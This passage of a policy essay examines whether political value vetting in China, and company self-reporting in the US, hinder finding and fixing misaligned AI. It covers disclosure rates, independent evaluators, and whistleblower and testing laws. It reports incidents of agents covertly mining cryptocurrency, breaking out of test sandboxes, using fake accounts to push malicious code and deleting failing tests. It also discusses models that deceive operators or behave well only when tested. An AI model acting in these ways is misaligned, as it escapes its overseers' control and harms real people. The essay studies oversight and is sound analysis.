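A team connected with Alibaba voluntarily reported a more surprising failure in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent called ROME. When its training servers raised security alerts, the team first suspected a misconfigured system or an outside attacker. It then matched the alerts to the agent's activity and found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told the agent to do either, and neither helped with its tasks. This was a control incident by the later American definition, and the team published it some months before the American companies' hacking cases became public.

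The ROME report is what we would expect if vetting mainly suppresses reports that contradict something the leadership has said, since the Communist Party has no doctrine about cryptocurrency mining by AI agents. It would be surprising if fear of the Chinese government silenced every report of failure. Publishing a paper showing that a registered model had misled users about the party's history would be a much harder test of Alibaba's candor.

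Ordinary commercial reasons probably explain much of the remaining gap. Chinese companies have less computing power for tests that don't improve a product, and they face less pressure at home from journalists and independent safety groups. The second reason is partly political, because the state restricts the press and civil society. A further problem is that the rules require Chinese companies to report illegal content to authorities who can suspend their services.

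### Fewer failures or fewer reports?

To tell whether a developer has become less candid, researchers have to estimate how many faults its models have without relying on its reports. A method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake would work here. Suppose two outside teams test the same model separately. One finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 12 faults are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 percent. If every fault is equally easy to find, the second team's 30 faults should also be about 30 percent of the total, which puts the total at about 100. If the developer reported 25 faults, it disclosed about a quarter of them.

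Suppose the developer reports only 12 faults in its next model. If the two teams estimate that this model has about 50 faults, the developer is nearly as candid as before and the model is better. If they still estimate 100, the developer has become less candid. Some faults are easier to find, so both teams will tend to find the same ones. This overlap makes the estimated total too low, so the developer looks more candid than it is. Comparing two models can still be informative if the bias is about the same for both.

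This is easiest with the Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. For closed American models, the teams would need the company's permission and the right to publish. Outsiders can't repeat incidents that happen during training, so an auditor would have to compare the company's reports with its security logs, as the ROME team compared alerts with its agent's activity. The American guidance already recommends keeping evidence and working with independent auditors. Near-misses would be especially worth checking because they leave no victim who might complain.

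An easier sign to check is who first reports each failure. If failures become rarer, both companies and outsiders should report fewer of them, but if companies only become more cautious about disclosure, a growing share of reports should come from leaks, victims and journalists, as news of Meta's case did.

The calculation is simpler for the US testing centre because the government knows how many evaluations it has finished. It could publish that number and the names of the models without revealing how to misuse any of them. Congress could then ask a cleared inspector to read a random sample of the unpublished reports and say how many contain real security secrets. If nearly all of them do, classification would seem a much more plausible reason for not publishing them than it does now.

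## Can a state that vets values find and fix misaligned AI?

Finding and fixing a misaligned model takes four steps. Someone has to notice the misalignment and report it, and then someone with authority has to believe the report and get the model fixed. Political value vetting can weaken any of these steps, though a state that vets values may also have more power than others to order repairs.

### Four steps from fault to repair

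Suppose each of the four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time when the ones before it have succeeded. The share of faults that get repaired is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent. If fear cuts the reporting rate to 40 percent and nothing else changes, the share falls to about 20 percent. Even if the state then made the other three steps perfect, it would fix only 40 percent of faults, slightly less than the original 41 percent. If vetting instead lowers every step to 70 percent, by removing some skilled people and making others a little more cautious, the share falls to 24 percent.

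A second channel for finding and fixing faults helps a lot. For example, an outside inspector could find faults and get them fixed without relying on the developer's staff. If each channel fixes 41 percent of faults and they fail independently, both miss 35 percent (0.59 × 0.59), so together they fix 65 percent.

Two channels staffed through the same political test aren't independent, because their staff are likely to keep quiet about the same things. Suppose half of all faults would embarrass a minister, and vetted staff report none of those and 80 percent of the rest. If one vetted channel fixes about 20 percent of all faults, adding a second would raise the total to 33 percent, while adding one free of the political test would raise it to 53 percent. Vetted channels alone could never fix more than 50 percent, however many the state added, because none would report the embarrassing half.

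All these rates are invented, and the contrast would be less sharp in practice because even frightened staff would report some embarrassing faults. The same arithmetic applies outside politics, for example to a company whose safety team and hired auditors both depend on its goodwill.

### Passing a political test

Officials who test a model for political conformity only have to check its answers, but evaluators who test its alignment have to find out what it does when it could gain by disobeying or deceiving its operators. A model that gives every approved political answer could still deceive them.

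Suppose 10 percent of models deceive their operators, and 95 percent of models pass the political test whether they deceive or not. A model that passes still has a 10 percent chance of being deceptive. If 95 percent of honest models but only half of deceptive ones pass an alignment test, a model that passes it has about a 5.5 percent chance of being deceptive.

The political test provides some evidence. If a model answers questions it was trained to refuse, its developer learns that the training didn't fully work. The developer learns much less from a pass, because a capable model that was hiding its aims would have strong reason to give the expected answers.

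Officials could easily assume that a model is safe because it passed political vetting. China's national standard has the words "Basic Safety Requirements" in its title, so a minister might think that any model that meets it is safe, although none of the 31 risks it lists covers an agent that deceives its operators. There is no public evidence that Chinese officials have made this mistake, and the experts who drafted the standard presumably know what it leaves out. The mistake would be most dangerous if the government then gave the model important work. Anthropic describes a threat in which models that governments rely on, for example to write critical code, use their access to manipulate decisions or plant security flaws.

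Alignment tests have a serious weakness too, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. If the deceptive models in the example did this and passed as often as honest ones, passing the alignment test would be as uninformative as passing the political one. The nonprofit evaluator METR warned in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic's evaluations could miss misaligned reasoning. In a review the following March, METR (2026) warned that models' awareness of testing might weaken the results.

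Even after a test has found misbehaviour, it is hard to rule out that a model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it access to the real internet, as the institute usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested.

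Even a government that dropped all political vetting wouldn't have a reliable alignment test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' training may just teach models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

### METR's review of Anthropic

While the tests are this unreliable, it matters a lot whether anyone can challenge how a developer interprets the results. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its own models, covering February to July. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it was very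 unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It also openly reported some failures. Mowshowitz's list of these in *Anthropic Risk Report* includes a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* came out on 20 October. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the methods behind the rating would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version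 made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Two people can agree that a model poses little risk and still disagree widely about the risk from the next one. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is misaligned, capable enough to do great harm, and able to get past the safeguards. With invented figures, someone who trusts the training and safeguards might put these chances at 5, 20 and 20 percent, which multiply to 0.2 percent. Someone who relies only on the model being too weak to do great harm might put them at 30, 1 and 70 percent, and get almost the same answer. If the next model is certainly capable enough and the other chances stay the same, the estimates become 1 percent and 21 percent.

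METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but criticized the argument for that conclusion. A reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic could have reported only the agreement. Political pressure would threaten this kind of criticism in particular, because a loyal official who accepts the approved conclusion has little reason to attack the argument for it.

The review's conditions were not ideal. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. This reflects well on Anthropic in this case, but METR could publish freely only because Anthropic let it.

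Anthropic has since given METR more access, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still tell readers about the redactions.

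METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, METR accepted that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

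Preparing for outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic found the three Claude break-ins it announced in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. They then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

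Finding the break-ins didn't establish what had caused them. According to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that the best explanation was misconfigured tests, not misaligned goals, then retreated from that position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled this better. No official line required Anthropic to choose the more favorable explanation, so a state that stopped vetting values would still have to deal with companies that judge themselves too generously.

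### The best case for the vetting state

A government with strong powers over companies may do much better at the steps that depend on those powers. China can require a company to register a public chatbot, test the model with its own questions and suspend the service. In the four-step example, making repairs certain would raise the share of faults fixed from 41 to 51 percent if staff still reported 80 percent of the faults they noticed, and from 20 to 26 percent if they reported only 40 percent.

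Compulsory testing could help more because officials wouldn't have to wait for a company's staff to speak up. Suppose frightened staff get 20 percent of faults fixed, and government testers, working independently, get 41 percent fixed. Together they would get 53 percent fixed, more than the 41 percent in a free country that relies on its companies alone. Testing could work this way for a fault that embarrasses only a private company. It would probably work much less well if a ministry had already adopted the model or the country's leader had praised it.

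The Communist Party also has a selfish reason to worry about misaligned AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) write that one of the party's fears is that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control. An engineer who reports a model that doesn't follow instructions might then seem vigilant rather than disloyal. In Morris's model, this would mean that officials become more suspicious of advisers who conceal faults, and that an honest warning carries less stigma.

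### China's safety framework and association

The fullest official account of this worry is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC, the internet regulator, released in September 2025. Experts from government-linked institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including loss of control over AI systems. It recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the framework also includes technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life.

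The framework isn't binding, but it could affect companies soon. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would. Ten days after the framework's release, the standards committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. The framework also has diplomatic uses, and an expert told China Daily that it brings China further into line with international norms. But Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is Chinese, which makes it better evidence of what Chinese specialists believe.

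Its weaknesses are mostly practical. It offers only stronger assessment as a countermeasure for flaws that spread from open-weight models to products built on them. China's system for evaluating the most dangerous risks lags behind the American one, and the science of measuring them is immature everywhere. Political content has been the main concern behind China's binding AI rules, and Sheehan and Singer don't expect that to change.

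The AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and mainly represents China in international discussions. Its members can study and test models, but the association has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or take one off the market.

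The CAC does have such powers, so the best hope for compulsory alignment testing in China is that it adds these tests to registration. But the officials who judge a company's political reliability would then also learn of its model's faults, so its engineers would have the same reason as Morris's adviser to keep quiet. Registration also covers only services open to the public. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic considered catastrophic harm from outside users' access to its models unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use. If the same is true of Chinese developers, the CAC would be checking models after the most dangerous period had begun.

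### Legal independence for testers

The best evidence for using independent testers comes from outside AI. In 1974 Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, from the Transportation Department so that it could criticise the department's agencies. The board can't make rules, but it says recipients have acted favourably on more than 80 percent of its recommendations. Investigators can evidently get faults fixed without the power to order repairs, as long as people believe them.

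An AI testing body with the same status would need a secure budget, a right to publish, and a director whom politicians couldn't dismiss for an unwelcome result. The US testing centre has none of these protections, and they might not be enough. A president may legally remove a member of the transportation board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump dismissed one, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown had to go to court to challenge it. In China, where courts work under party leadership, a law granting independence would offer even less protection.

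### Protecting people who report

Whistleblower laws directly address the reporting step. The three main AI whistleblower laws differ in whom they cover and what those people may report.

| | Who gets protection | What they may report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California law, since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Serious dangers from catastrophic risks, and breaches of the law | Smaller harms |
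| EU rules, since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Dangerous conduct that the Act allows |
| US federal bill, introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, and serious dangers to public safety or national security | Only a proposal |

California sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An agent that deletes failing tests would rarely qualify, though it could be an early sign of something worse. The law does require large developers to let staff report concerns anonymously within the company and to update them monthly on the company's response. California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees who report lawbreaking. The federal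 bill is better suited to alignment problems because it would protect someone who reported a serious danger even if the danger broke no law.

Nobody seems to have measured whether these laws increase reports about AI. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about 17 percent of them. The share was much higher in health care, where whistleblowers can receive part of the money the government recovers. This suggests that rewards may work better than promises of protection from retaliation. But a misaligned model may not have harmed anyone yet, so there may be no recovered money to share with the person who reports it.

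These laws protect engineers from their employers but offer much less protection against the government that receives their reports, because the same officials would have to enforce them.

### Private and foreign evaluators

A private evaluator doesn't have to pass a government's political test, but it may depend on the company it is supposed to check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

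Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in saying METR can't be a meaningful check. A month later METR published its criticism of the misalignment rating, and preparing records for METR had already exposed a break-in that Anthropic's own search had missed. But Anthropic could end the arrangement when the findings become too damaging. A law requiring such access would prevent that, provided the government didn't then choose evaluators for their politics.

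A foreign evaluator is independent of both the company and its government. The British institute published what Mythos 5 had done, even though the model had reached real people because the institute chose to leave the internet connected. American and British evaluators can also search downloadable Chinese models for faults that Chinese staff might hesitate to report.

Officials are less likely to believe foreign evaluators, though. Chinese officials have good reason to suspect an American agency that finds fault with Chinese products, and American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese laboratory. An evaluator can reduce this distrust by publishing the exact test along with the result. A Chinese laboratory could then rerun the test on its own copy of the model, and its engineers could show their superiors the fault without asking them to trust a foreign government.
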